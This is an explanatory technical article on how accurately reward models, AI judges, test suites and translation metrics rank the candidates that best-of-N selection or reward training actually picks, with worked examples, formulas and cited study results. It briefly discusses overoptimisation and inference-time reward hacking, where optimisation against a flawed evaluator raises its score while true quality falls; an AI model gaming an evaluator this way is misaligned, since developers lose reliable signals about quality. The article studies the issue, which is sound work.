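# Measuring how accurate an evaluator is on the candidates that selection picks

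## Evaluators, selection and the usual agreement scores

An evaluator is anything that scores candidate outputs so that a person or a program can choose among them. In AI development it may be a reward model (a neural network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers people tend to prefer), a language model instructed to act as a judge, a suite of software tests, or a metric that rates translations. Developers usually validate an evaluator by its average agreement with labels they trust, over a broad sample of outputs. They then use it to pick out the few outputs with the highest scores, or to train a model to produce more outputs like those. An evaluator can agree well with the labels on average and still be wrong about the highest-scoring outputs, so developers need to measure its accuracy on those separately.

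### Many answers, one choice

*Claude 4*, Anthropic's May 2025 announcement of Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, reports the two models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. In the ordinary set-up, they scored 72.5% and 72.7%. Anthropic then used more computation to sample several attempts at each problem, discarded the patches that broke tests already visible in the repository, and had an internal scoring model choose one of the remaining attempts. The scores rose to 79.4% and 80.2%. Some of that rise may come from the test filter rather than the scoring model, since the announcement gives only the combined result.

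The attempts at one problem form a candidate pool, the set of K outputs that selection chooses from. The scoring model is the evaluator. The visible tests are also an evaluator, with only two possible scores. Ground truth is the quality we want, or the best available label of it. Here, it is whether the patch actually fixes the problem. Much of the literature calls the evaluator a proxy because it stands in for ground truth.

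Good labels are often too expensive to collect in bulk, so experimenters use a stronger evaluator, called a gold evaluator, as the ground truth. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) established this approach in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They replaced human labellers with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and used its labels to train the evaluators under study, which were reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

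Choosing well among N attempts can raise the success rate from pass@1, the success rate of a single attempt, to at most pass@N, the chance that at least one of the N succeeds. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) cites the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 4, a benchmark of agentic tasks, where OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gains 13.0 points and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 gains 20.9 points between pass@1 and pass@5. A perfect evaluator would achieve that whole gain, but real evaluators achieve only part of it. In the paper's experiments, smaller models scored pools of 128 of their own solutions to mathematics, coding and puzzle problems, and even the best scoring method levelled off 14.3 points below pass@128 on average.

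### Best-of-N

The simplest form of selection is best-of-N, which draws N candidates, uses the evaluator to give them scores s₁, …, s_N, and keeps the candidate with the highest score. N is the selection budget. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that best-of-N does not change the underlying model and that "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques.

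For a single prompt, only the order of the scores matters, and the order near the top can depend on very small differences. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) examines an AI judge's scores for five recorded runs at each of 36 tasks. All 180 scores lay between 0.346 and 0.625, and in 14 of the tasks the highest score led the second-highest by less than 0.02. Ties are worse because they leave the choice to chance. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) imagines four candidates of true quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A perfect evaluator would return the first, but if a judge gives all four the same score, the expected quality of the selected candidate is about 0.74.

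Selection can also run over many prompts at once, as when a developer scores a large stock of answers and keeps the top 30% as training data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, point out that this is a different decision from best-of-N on a single prompt. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt doesn't change which answer best-of-N picks for that prompt, but it may change which answers are in the top 30%.

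### Training against a reward

Instead of choosing among a model's outputs, developers can change the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The danger is that the model drifts far from where it started in pursuit of score, so the usual objective includes a penalty for distance. Write π₀ for the starting model, π for the model in training and r(x, y) for the evaluator's score of answer y to prompt x. Training then maximises

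average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. KL divergence measures how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from that of the starting model. To compute it, one samples answers from the trained model and averages log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x). It is zero when the two distributions are identical.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the exact solution of this problem, in which the best model multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r(x, y)/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If two answers were equally likely at the start and their scores differ by 2β, ideal training makes the higher-scoring answer e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the other. Halving β without changing the scores raises the ratio to about 55. Training with a weak penalty therefore concentrates the model on the answers the evaluator scores highest,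 much as a large N does.

Selection pressure is how far selection or training pushes towards high evaluator scores, and it can be measured by N or by KL divergence. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is at most log N − (N − 1)/N. With natural logarithms, this bound is 0.64 nats for N = 4, 1.84 for N = 16 and 5.91 for N = 1,000. The true value can be lower. For example, a model that always returned the same answer would have a KL of zero at every N, because there would be nothing to choose from. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) argues that the true value is close to the bound for language models, because they have so many possible responses. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives a tighter bound.

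KL works well as a measure within one method but poorly for comparing methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N for a similar amount of optimisation, and they advise against using KL to compare optimisation algorithms. Their experiments also showed that past some point, evaluator scores kept rising while the gold score fell. This effect, called overoptimisation, is the reason selection pressure is worth measuring.

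### The four usual scores

Suppose a test set contains n candidates, and candidate i has evaluator score sᵢ and true quality qᵢ. Validation relies mostly on four statistics.

- Pairwise accuracy is the share of candidate pairs that the evaluator puts in the same order as ground truth: C / [n(n − 1)/2], where C is the number of pairs in the right order.
- Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order: (C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2], where D is the number in the wrong order. Without ties it equals twice the pairwise accuracy minus one.
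- Pearson's r measures how closely scores and qualities follow a straight line: Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(qᵢ − q̄) / √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ(qᵢ − q̄)²], where s̄ and q̄ are the means.
- Spearman's ρ is Pearson's r applied to ranks instead of raw values. Without ties it is 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)], where dᵢ is the difference between candidate i's rank by score and its rank by quality.

Researchers commonly evaluate reward models by their accuracy on a fixed set of labelled pairs, according to *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024). This practice has carried over to AI judges. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often its judge scores a successful agent run above a failed run at the same task, and reports 78.3% for its best configuration. Buvanesh and colleagues use the complement, the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which the incorrect solution scores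 at least as high as the correct one.

Correlations need a little more care because they don't all compare the same things. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, compute pairwise accuracy on 16,038 human votes between answers, but their Spearman and Kendall correlations compare two rankings of 20 language models. An evaluator could rank the 20 models well and still be unreliable on individual answers. Landesberg writes that when a correlation over individual answers is around 0.5, teams often assume the judge is safe to optimise against.

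*RewardBench 2* (2025), itself an accuracy benchmark, describes good accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for successful training against a reward model.

An average agreement score is enough to compare evaluators if scores and true qualities follow a joint normal distribution, the bell curve in two dimensions. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) shows that pairwise accuracy p and Pearson's r then determine each other, through p = ½ + arcsin(r)/π. The expected gain from picking the top-scored of K candidates, compared with a random pick, is r · σ · e_K, where σ is the standard deviation of true quality and e_K is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. The evaluator with the higher pairwise accuracy therefore has the higher expected gain at every pool size. Extra candidates are a weak substitute for accuracy. An evaluator with 61.5% pairwise accuracy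 needs 907 candidates to match what one with 79.4% achieves with eight. However, these results all depend on the joint normal assumption, which forces the evaluator to be about as good at the top of its ranking as everywhere else.

### Two evaluators and 1,000 candidates

Without that assumption, good average agreement need not lead to good selection at all. For example, a pool might contain 1,000 candidates, all of different true quality, ranked from 1 (worst) to 1,000 (best).

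Evaluator A orders 990 of them correctly but puts the ten worst at the very top, in their correct order among themselves. Each of the 990 good-to-middling candidates slides down ten places to make room, so its rank difference is 10. Each of the ten worst jumps up 990 places. The sum of squared differences is

990 × 10² + 10 × 990² = 99,000 + 9,801,000 = 9,900,000,

and Spearman's ρ is 1 − 6 × 9,900,000 / (1,000 × 999,999) = 0.94. For pairwise accuracy, the pool contains 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs. A gets a pair wrong only when it sets one of the ten worst against one of the other 990, which makes 10 × 990 = 9,900 errors, or 2.0%. Its accuracy is 98.0%.

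Evaluator B ranks the best 100 candidates first, in the correct order, and shuffles the other 900 at random. The top 100 contribute nothing to the sum of squared rank differences. A random shuffle of m items contributes m(m² − 1)/6 on average, which for m = 900 is 121,499,850. Spearman's ρ is therefore about 1 − 6 × 121,499,850 / (1,000 × 999,999) = 0.27. The shuffled group contains 900 × 899 / 2 = 404,550 pairs, and B gets about half of them, 202,275, wrong. That is 40.5% of all pairs, so B's pairwise accuracy is 59.5%.

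Pearson's r depends on the actual values, but it equals Spearman's ρ if scores and qualities are both evenly spaced. By all four statistics, A is excellent and B is weak.

Top-k precision is the share of the k highest-scored candidates that are truly good, which here means among the ten best. A's ten highest-scored candidates are the ten worst in the pool, so its top-10 precision is 0. B's are the ten best, so its top-10 precision is 1. If selection takes only the highest-scored candidate from the pool of 1,000, A picks the tenth-worst and B picks the best. The normal model predicts the reverse. Under that model, A's 98.0% accuracy implies r = 0.998 and almost all of the available gain, while B's 59.5% implies r = 0.29 and less than a third of it.

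| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's ρ | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.96 | 0.19 |
| Pairwise accuracy, all pairs | 98.0% | 59.5% |
| Pairwise accuracy, pairs with at least one of the evaluator's own top ten | 0.5% | 100% |
| Top-10 precision | 0 | 1 |

Both evaluators are artificial, and how closely real ones resemble A is an empirical question. How we judge A also depends on N, because a draw of four candidates will usually include none of the ten bad ones. *Whether or Where?* (2026) works out this dependence in general.

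The table's fourth row shows where the disagreement comes from. Of the 499,500 pairs, only 9,945, or 2%, include at least one of an evaluator's ten highest-scored candidates. These are the 45 pairs within the ten and the 9,900 between the ten and everything else. An evaluator can get nearly all of them wrong, as A does, and still have an accuracy of 98% over all pairs. On those 9,945 pairs alone, A gets 45 right and B gets all of them right. Both rows use the same statistic on different candidates, so anyone who validates an evaluator for selection has to decide first which candidates the accuracy figure should cover.

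## What a single agreement score hides

Evaluator A is hypothetical, but an evaluator that chooses badly can also get a high correlation on an ordinary test set. The usual cause is the test set's composition, which may include answers to many prompts, a few terrible candidates, or a far wider range of quality than the candidates compared during selection.

### Pooling across prompts

Best-of-N compares answers to the same prompt, whereas a correlation over a whole test set also compares answers to different prompts. If a judge gives low scores to every answer to a hard prompt and high scores to every answer to an easy one, its scores will correlate with quality across the test set, even if it can't distinguish good answers from bad ones to the same prompt.

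Translation researchers have built evaluators with this defect. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) uses these "sentinel" metrics to check methods of validating translation metrics. One sentinel receives only the source sentence, and another receives only the reference, a human translation that metrics use for comparison. Neither receives the translation it scores, so each gives all translations of a sentence the same score and can't be used to choose among them. Their scores can still correlate with human ratings over many sentences, because some sentences are harder to translate than others and a metric can learn to recognise the harder ones.

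To separate the two kinds of agreement, we can split each score into the average score for its prompt and the deviation from that average, and do the same for true quality. The overall correlation is then

r = r_between · √(B_s · B_q) + r_within · √(W_s · W_q).

Here r_between is the correlation between the prompt averages, and r_within is the correlation between the deviations from those averages. B_s is the share of score variance that lies between prompts, W_s = 1 − B_s is the share within prompts, and B_q and W_q are the same shares for true quality. Only the deviations can affect which answer best-of-N picks.

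Landesberg measured both parts on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Each prompt had four answers from Llama models: two from a 70-billion-parameter model under the same instructions, one from that model under different instructions, and one from a 405-billion-parameter model. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and reference scores released with the data served as ground truth. The overall correlation was 0.47, but the within-prompt correlation was 0.27. Picking the answer with the highest GPT-5 score captured 21.0% of the improvement that perfect selection would bring over a random pick (the recovery). That pick was the best answer for 31.6% of prompts (the top-1 accuracy), against 25% for chance.

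The variance shares explain most of the gap between the two correlations. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. The within-prompt term of the formula is therefore 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19), or about 0.06 of the overall correlation of 0.47. If the variance shares and the agreement between prompts had stayed the same, the overall correlation would have been 0.41 even if GPT-5's scores had carried no information about which answer to a prompt was better, and only 0.63 if the within-prompt correlation had been perfect.

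This main experiment used one judge and one scoring format, and it took the released reference scores as given, although they are themselves a stand-in for quality. Landesberg therefore ran five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Overall r | Within-prompt r | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
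| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The overall correlation was higher than the within-prompt correlation for every judge, but it still ranked the five judges in the same order as recovery did. The within-prompt correlation swapped Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini. Five judges on one set of prompts are too few to tell which correlation ranks judges better.

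The overall correlation is a much worse guide to how well a judge will choose on a different set of prompts. Landesberg also tested 512 mathematics problems with answers labelled correct or incorrect, where only 30% of the variance in correctness was between prompts. The overall correlation was 0.38, lower than in the main experiment, but recovery was higher, at 30%. In a pilot with four answers per prompt from a single model, the overall correlation was 0.70 and recovery was 2.2%, although the recovery estimate is very rough because the pilot had only 24 prompts.

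Raising the overall correlation doesn't necessarily improve selection either. Landesberg rescaled the five judges' scores to match the reference scores more closely, using curves that never reverse the order of two scores. The overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, but recovery fell by 0.3 percentage points. None of these experiments involved training a model against a judge, so the results apply directly only to a single round of selection.

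Translation metrics show the same gap. *Ties Matter* (2023) distinguishes a pooled correlation, computed over all translations at once, from a per-sentence correlation, computed separately for each source sentence and then averaged. WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, switched from the per-sentence version to the pooled one in its 2021 metrics competition, and in 2022 used both, along with a version grouped by translation system. *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues, 2024) compared the pooled and per-sentence versions on English–German translations from 2023, using equal sample sizes. For xCOMET-XL, a neural metric, Spearman's ρ with expert ratings was 0.71 over all translations and 0.46 among translations of the same sentence.

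BLEU, an older metric that counts word sequences shared with the reference, rose instead, from 0.19 to 0.30. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that this is because it was originally designed to compare translations of the same source. Pooling can therefore understate a metric's ability to choose between translations as well as overstate it. If a metric's average score per sentence is only weakly related to quality, r_between is low and lowers the overall figure, but this doesn't affect the choice between two translations of one sentence.

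### Tied scores

Under the joint normal model, the gain from selection is proportional to the correlation. Recovery should therefore equal the within-prompt correlation, which would put GPT-5's recovery in the main experiment at 27%, but it was 21%. Landesberg gives several possible reasons for the shortfall, most prominently ties. GPT-5 could return any whole number from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values. It gave equal scores to 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt, whereas the reference scores tied for 16%. For 99% of prompts, at least two answers shared the highest score.

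Leaving tied pairs out of an accuracy figure can hide this problem. When GPT-5 gave two answers different scores, its order matched the reference order 67.6% of the time. Counting ties as half right lowers the figure to 55.2%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

A tie could mean that the judge can't tell two answers apart, or that it can but the scoring format doesn't record the difference. Landesberg tested this by showing GPT-5 two answers together and asking which was better. On 7,000 matched pairs, the share of ties fell from 59.8% with separate scoring to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Both recovery figures are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer. The 3,662 pairs that had tied under separate scoring despite having different reference scores are clearer evidence that separate scoring had lost much of the information. GPT-5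 now chose one answer in 97.9% of these pairs, and its choices were right 78.5% of the time.

The improvement from pairwise judging did not reliably carry over to choosing among four answers, so developers should test it on best-of-4 before using it there. Landesberg had judges compare all six pairs in each set of four, and recovery was lower than with separate scores: 12.3% against 26.2% for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, and 68.6% against 79.8% for GPT-5 on 40 prompts. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. In an analysis of 3,741 other prompts, recovery was higher with pairwise judging (51.3% against 20.7%), but almost none of those prompts had all six comparisons.

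### Outliers in the translation competitions

The best-documented cases of outliers come from WMT's competition for metrics. In 2019, its organisers compared metrics with human ratings of 233 translation systems in 18 language pairs. For each pair, they correlated each metric's scores for the systems with the systems' average human ratings. The correlations looked excellent. Even BLEU, a metric from 2002, reached 0.97 for English–German in one widely used implementation.

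*Results of the WMT19 Metrics Shared Task* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2019) recomputed the correlations using only the best systems. For English–German, BLEU's correlation fell below 0.5 with the top 10 systems and became negative with the top six or four. The standard metrics' correlations clearly fell as weaker systems were removed in seven of the 18 language pairs. *Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation in Many Languages via Zero-Shot Paraphrasing* (2020) reports that among the top four systems, BLEU's correlation was negative in five language pairs. This was a problem for researchers, who mostly use metrics to compare a strong system with a slightly stronger one.

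Ma and colleagues traced the figure of 0.97 largely to a single English–German system that was far worse than the rest. One such system can produce a high correlation for any metric that recognises it as bad. Suppose n systems show no relation at all between metric score and human rating, and we add one system that lies d standard deviations below their average on both. The correlation over all n + 1 systems is then

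d² / (d² + n + 1).

With 20 unrelated systems, an outlier at d = 5 gives a correlation of 0.54, and one at d = 10 gives 0.83.

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, found real cases almost this extreme. They measured each system's distance from the median human rating, in units of the median absolute deviation (scaled by 1.483), and dropped systems more than 2.5 units away. They used medians because outliers barely affect them. This removed two of the 22 English–German systems. YiSi-2, a metric that compares a translation directly with its source, then saw its correlation with human ratings fall from 0.92 to −0.01. BLEU's correlation fell from 0.97 to 0.81 for English–German and from 0.85 to 0.58 for English–Kazakh. In other language pairs, such as Lithuanian–English, removing the outlier hardly changed the results for most metrics.

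Outliers can also lower a correlation. For Gujarati–English, YiSi-2's correlation rose from −0.57 to 0.82 when Mathur and colleagues removed one bad system that the metric had scored highly. They caution against reporting only the correlation computed without outliers in such cases. This error matters most to anyone selecting by score, because selection will pick a terrible candidate that has a high score.

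Landesberg produced the same inflation with single answers. Each Chatbot Arena prompt came with a fifth, deliberately unhelpful answer, which the main analysis left out. Adding it raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, even though GPT-5 was no better at telling the other four answers apart. Bad candidates can therefore inflate measures designed for selection just as easily, so the test pool should resemble the pool the evaluator will select from.

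### A narrow range of quality

Ma and colleagues concluded that if the human ratings were sound, BLEU was no longer reliable for judging the best systems. Their result could also be due to what statisticians call restriction of range, where correlation falls in any narrow band of quality even if the evaluator's errors stay the same size.

Suppose an evaluator's score is true quality plus an independent error, with standard deviations σ_q and σ_e. The correlation between score and quality is

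r = σ_q / √(σ_q² + σ_e²).

If we keep only a band of candidates in which the standard deviation of quality is u times as large, the correlation becomes

r′ = u · r / √(1 − r² + u² · r²).

Under the joint normal model, the same formula holds for a band of evaluator scores, where u is the ratio of the scores' standard deviations. In the table below, quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, and errors have a standard deviation of 5 points.

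| Candidates | Standard deviation of quality | Standard deviation of errors | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.0 | 5 | 0.89 |
| Best tenth | 4.1 | 5 | 0.64 |
| Middle tenth | 0.7 | 5 | 0.14 |
| Worst tenth | 4.1 | 5 | 0.64 |

The evaluator is equally accurate everywhere, but its correlation falls from 0.89 to 0.64 among the best candidates. It falls much further in the middle, where candidates are more tightly packed. A low correlation at the top could mean that the evaluator makes larger errors there, or only that the candidates are close together, in which case choosing the wrong one matters less. Comparing the size of the errors in each band would distinguish the two explanations.

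Peyrard reported in 2019 that automatic summarisation metrics disagree with each other about high-scoring summaries. *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range* (Bhandari, Gour and colleagues, 2020) repeated the analysis with the scoring range split into three equal bands. On one dataset, Kendall's τ between the metrics BERTScore and ROUGE-2 was 0.66 over the full range, 0.33 in the top band, 0.38 in the middle and 0.24 at the bottom. Agreement was therefore lower in all three narrow bands, not just the top one. The experiment compared metrics with each other rather than with human judgements, so it doesn't show whether their errors were larger at the top.

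Mathur and colleagues made a similar reply about translation, and also objected that four systems are very few. Going from all systems to the top four changes both the size of the sample and the quality of the systems in it, so they instead moved a window of fixed size from the worst systems to the best. With four systems per window, the results varied widely. For German–English, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was 1 on the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 on the top four. Larger windows gave steadier results but no consistent decline towards the top. Mathur and colleagues concluded that 10 to 15 systems per language pair, the usual number, were too few to say whether metrics become less reliable as quality rises.

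Later studies had more data. Wu, Cohen and Sennrich (2024), in *Evaluating Automatic Metrics with Incremental Machine Translation Systems*, used six years of Google Translate output, with 56 to 63 versions of the system for each of 12 language pairs. They assumed that newer versions were better and counted how often a metric preferred the newer of two versions less than a year apart. In windows of 36 versions, accuracy most often declined over time. Every metric showed a clear decline in at least seven language pairs and flat or rising accuracy in the others. This is better evidence for a decline than the 2019 results, but it doesn't rule out restriction of range. If Google's progress slowed, the later versions would be closer in quality and harder to rank.

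The study by Agrawal and colleagues has the same weakness. It separately examined source sentences whose translations were all free of major errors, again with equal sample sizes. xCOMET-XL's correlation among translations of the same sentence fell from 0.46 to 0.25. Sample size can't explain that drop, but the ratings of these translations all fell in a narrow band, and many were identical. The correlation for GEMBA-MQM, which uses GPT-4 to find errors, fell only from 0.46 to 0.37 on the same translations, so some metrics distinguish close candidates better than others.

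*Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) reports a result that restriction of range can't explain. The study added human translations to the machine translations that metrics had to score. Expert raters put the human translations clearly above all the machine output, so adding them widened the range of quality. That should have raised the correlations, but they fell sharply. The metrics were failing to identify the best translations in the set, which is the most direct evidence here of a real weakness in scoring the best candidates.

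Deviyani and Diaz (2025) found the opposite pattern in *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy*. They damaged translations, for example by dropping a word or swapping two, and counted how often a metric scored the original above the damaged copy. Accuracy was low for poor translations and rose almost steadily with quality, in line with earlier work by Fomicheva and Specia. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because a dropped word probably stands out more in a clean sentence than in one already full of mistakes. Noticing such damage is also a different task from choosing between two good translations, which is what selection at the top requires.

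### When an overall score is the right one

An overall score suits some uses. If a developer wants to know which of two models gives better answers on average, the judge's errors on individual answers partly cancel out over thousands of prompts. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) notes that BLEU correlated above 0.9 with human ratings of whole systems translating into English, but below 0.5 with ratings of single sentences. The first figure is the relevant one for ranking systems. Landesberg accepts that overall agreement is often appropriate for comparing models, and *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) argues that the intended use should decide whether a validation measure counts as system-level. A pooled score also suits selection over many prompts at once, where answers to different prompts compete with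 each other.

Averaging removes only errors that vary from answer to answer, not a bias for or against a particular model. *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* (von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak, 2024) studied XCOMET on Chinese–English translations, where it had a respectable 0.65 correlation with human ratings of individual segments. An XCOMET score of 0.7 corresponded to an average human rating of −5.2 for the best system and −10.2 for the worst, on a scale where 0 means no errors. XCOMET therefore overrated the worst system, NLLB-Greedy, and ranked it 12th instead of 15th. More test sentences would not fix this, so a developer comparing models needs to check the metric's average error for each model separately. The paper did this by fitting a separate curve from metric score to human rating for every system.

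## Which scores selection reads

A developer who keeps the best of N candidates makes little use of most of the evaluator's scores. To see which scores matter, we can describe each candidate by its score quantile u, which is its position in the evaluator's ranking from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). The quality curve Q(u) is the average true quality of the candidates at quantile u. It rises with u if the evaluator is good and is flat if the evaluator scores at random.

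### The best-of-N formula

The expected true quality of the candidate that best-of-N picks is

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N u^(N−1) du.

To prove the formula, suppose that N candidates are drawn independently and no two have the same score. A candidate at quantile u outscores any one of the other candidates with probability u, so it outscores all N − 1 of them with probability u^(N−1). Quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so each candidate contributes the average of Q(u) · u^(N−1) over that range. Adding the equal contributions of all N candidates gives the formula.

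Best-of-N gives quantile u of the ranking a weight of N u^(N−1). *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) analyses best-of-N in these terms, and *Whether or Where?* derives several of the consequences below. The total weight above a quantile t is 1 − t^N, which is the chance that at least one of the N candidates lands there. For the 99th percentile and N = 64, it is 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or about 47%.

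| N | Weight on the bottom half | Weight on the top 10% | Weight on the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 4 | 6% | 34% | 4% |
| 16 | 0.002% | 81% | 15% |
| 64 | almost 0 | 99.9% | 47% |
| 256 | almost 0 | almost 100% | 92% |

If selection breaks tied scores at random, we replace Q within each tied group with the group's average. For multiple prompts, we rank each prompt's candidates separately and then average the curves.

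If best-of-N draws N candidates without replacement from a finite pool of K, the candidate ranked j-th from the bottom is selected with probability exactly C(j−1, N−1) / C(K, N), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A developer who has labelled one pool can use the same labels to compute V(N) for every N up to K.

### Where average agreement is enough

At N = 2 the weight is 2u, a straight line, so the whole ranking matters. The gain over a random pick is then exactly twice the covariance between score quantile and true quality. If we also express true quality as a quantile, this becomes

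V(2) = ½ + ρ/6,

where ρ is Spearman's correlation. Average agreement is therefore the right measure for choosing between two candidates.

*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for answers that are either correct or incorrect. Let π be the share of the model's answers that are correct, and let AUROC be the chance that the evaluator scores a random correct answer above a random incorrect one. Picking the higher-scored of two answers, instead of sampling just one, raises the success rate by 2π(1 − π)(AUROC − ½).

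With very large N, only the top of the ranking counts, and V(N) approaches the value of Q at u = 1. For correct and incorrect answers, this limit is

πL / (πL + 1 − π),

where L is how many times likelier a correct answer is than an incorrect one to get a score at the very top. If 30% of answers are correct and L = 7, the success rate levels off at 75%, however many samples the developer pays for. AUROC puts almost no constraint on L, because L depends on a tiny part of the ranking.

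### Evaluators A and B at different budgets

Evaluator A, from the earlier example, ordered 990 of 1,000 candidates correctly but put the ten worst at the top. Evaluator B ranked the best 100 correctly and ordered the rest at random. We can calculate how each performs at any budget if we treat the 1,000 candidates as representative of a much larger pool and measure true quality by quantile.

For A, a candidate at score quantile u has true quantile u + 0.01 below the 99th percentile and u − 0.99 above it. For B, the true quantile is u in the top tenth and averages 0.45 everywhere else. Putting these curves into the formula gives

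V_A(N) = N/(N+1) − 0.99 + 0.99^N,

V_B(N) = N/(N+1) − 0.45 · 0.9^N · (N−1)/(N+1).

The term N/(N+1) is what a perfect evaluator would achieve.

| N | Evaluator A | Evaluator B | Perfect evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 256 | 0.08 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

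A is the better evaluator up to N = 12, and B is better from N = 13. A's results peak at N = 9, and from N = 69 they are worse than a random pick. (With exactly 1,000 candidates and no replacement, A's result at N = 256 would be 0.06 instead of 0.08.) A developer who relied on the usual agreement scores, which all favoured A, would therefore choose the better evaluator for best-of-4, but for best-of-256 would get worse results than by picking at random. A comparison between the two evaluators has to specify N.

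### The value of one more sample

*Whether or Where?* also gives a formula for what an extra candidate adds:

V(N+1) − V(N) = ∫₀¹ u^N (1 − u) dQ(u).

Here dQ(u) is the small rise or fall in the quality curve at u. An extra candidate changes the result only if it outscores the current best. It moves the best score from below u to above u if all N earlier candidates are below u, which has probability u^N, and the new one is above u, which has probability 1 − u. The product, u^N(1 − u), is largest at u = N/(N+1). At N = 64, the 65th candidate's value depends mostly on whether Q is rising or falling near the 98.5th percentile.

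Because u^N (1 − u) is never negative, V(N) can fall only if Q falls somewhere. A small dip in Q need not lower V(N), since rises elsewhere in the curve can outweigh it. On public data from real reward models, *Whether or Where?* found few cases of low quality among the top scores, all of them in code generation.

The two effects oppose each other in evaluator A. When the number of candidates goes from N to N + 1, the steady rise in the evaluator's curve adds 1/[(N+1)(N+2)], and the curve's drop from 1 to 0 at the 99th percentile subtracts 0.01 · 0.99^N. Going from eight candidates to nine adds 0.0111 and subtracts 0.0092. Going from nine to ten adds 0.00909 and subtracts 0.00914, so the results start to get worse.

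More generally, V(N) has no more turning points than Q. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V(N) does the same or moves in only one direction, so a developer can safely stop at the first extra sample that doesn't help. Khalaf and colleagues state a stronger result, that V(N) has at most one turning point for any bounded, non-negative true reward. This seems too strong. Suppose Q is 0.3 in the bottom half of the ranking, 0.9 from the 50th to the 95th percentile, 0.1 from the 95th to the 99.9th, and 1 in the top 0.1%. V(N) then rises to 0.72 at N = 4, falls to 0.18 at N = 76, and recovers to 0.67 at N = 1,000. A developer who stopped at the first decline would miss the recovery, though few would want to draw enough samples to reach it.

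### Defects that stay hidden

Suppose two evaluators have the same quality curve except in the top fraction δ of their scores. Their results can differ only when the winning candidate comes from that fraction, so

|V(N) − V′(N)| ≤ R · [1 − (1 − δ)^N] ≤ R · Nδ,

where R is the difference between the best and worst possible quality. If the two curves differ by a constant amount throughout the top fraction, the gap in results is exactly that amount times the expression in square brackets. The bound therefore can't be improved without knowing more about the curves.

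| N | Defect in the top 1% | Defect in the top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 63% |

The table shows how much of a defect's full effect appears at each budget N. A defect in the top fraction δ of scores has almost no effect when N is far below 1/δ, and about 63% of its full effect when N = 1/δ. Evaluator A's defect covers the top 1%, so A looks excellent at N = 4 but fails when N is in the hundreds.

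A test suite that only passes or fails candidates behaves in a similar way. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a system that draws N candidates and submits a random one of those that pass, or fails if none do. Compared with a suite that passes just as many correct candidates but no wrong ones, the loss in success rate is at most N times the false-positive rate, the share of wrong candidates that pass. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the loss is at most 1.6 percentage points at N = 16, but at N = 1,000 the bound reaches 100 percentage points and no longer rules out any loss.

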